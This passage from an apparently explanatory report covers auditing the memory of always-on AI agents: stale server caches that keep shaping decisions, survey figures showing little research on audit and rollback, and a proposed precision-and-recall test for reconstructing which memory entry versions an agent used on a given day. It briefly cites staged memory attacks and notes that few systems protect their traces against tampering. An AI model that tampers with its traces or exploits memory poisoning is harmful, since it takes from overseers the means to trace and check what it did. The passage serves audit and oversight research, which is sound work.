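The other finding, by Zhang and Yang, is that text removed from a request can still affect a model's decisions through the server's cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. When a harness abandons part of a run, it may remove the text from the next request while the server keeps the cached results. In 25 of 63 cases, these leftover results changed a decision. Clearing and rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where the server keeps a session open across the interruption.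 In such a system, an entry may have influenced the model even if it is missing from the captured request.

### How much research covers audit

In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues labelled each of 435 works with the stages of memory use it addressed. Of these, 269 addressed retrieval, 200 writing, 88 audit, 66 forgetting and 27 rollback. A work could have several labels, so the 88 audit works, about 20 percent of the total, aren't all studies of auditing. A second person coded 236 of the works without seeing the first labels, and the agreement on stages was 0.82.

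Ding and colleagues call the work on auditing memory "shallow where it exists". They explain that an audit depends on the system having already saved where each entry came from and which entries an action relied on. Without those records, an auditor can inspect only the current state of memory. Their most concrete example of an audit tool is an interface that lets users edit an agent's memories and watch how its behaviour changes. It can show what an entry does now, but not what the agent had in memory during an earlier run.

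The true share of research on audit may be lower than 20 percent, because Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on governance and recovery. The share of each year's works that dealt with forgetting, audit or rollback rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 46 percent in 2026.

The survey of evidence tracing by Wang and colleagues is smaller and more specialised. It covers 71 works, found by following citations from 15 starting points. Of these works, 26 are benchmarks or datasets. None of the benchmarks tests the complete chain from the sources through memory and tool use to the final action. The survey also found few systems that protect their traces against tampering.

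Both surveys found a shortage of work on accounting for what agents did. Ding and colleagues counted the topics that works address, while Wang and colleagues examined what benchmarks evaluate. Wang and colleagues had no independent second coder and warn that their tables may omit existing work.

### Scoring a reconstruction

To test reconstruction directly, researchers would need runs for which they had saved every prompt. They would hide the prompts, let the memory store change for days or weeks, and give an investigator only some of the remaining records. The investigator would name the entry versions that had been active, and the researchers would check the answer against the prompts.

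Two standard measures would suit this test. Precision is the share of the named versions that were active, and recall is the share of the active versions that the investigator named. Applied to the refund of 3 March, where the active versions were m2 with the 200-euro limit and m3, they give these scores:

| Evidence used | Versions named | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search repeated on 20 March | m4, m2 (50 euros), m1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
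| Store history for 3 March | m1, m2 (200 euros), m3, m5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Search record of 3 March | m2 (200 euros), m3, m1 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Saved prompt | m2 (200 euros), m3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The scoring would have to compare versions as well as identifiers. Otherwise it would count the repeated search as having found m2, even though the search returned the wrong wording.

Such a test would still use staged runs, as the three experiments did. Deng and colleagues used synthetic conversations, Tan and colleagues carried out the attacks themselves, and Shah and Kathrotia planted the faults. All three groups controlled the system and had the records they needed. An investigator who arrives weeks after a real incident may have neither the control nor the records, so the accuracy figures from these experiments shouldn't be applied to a real investigation.
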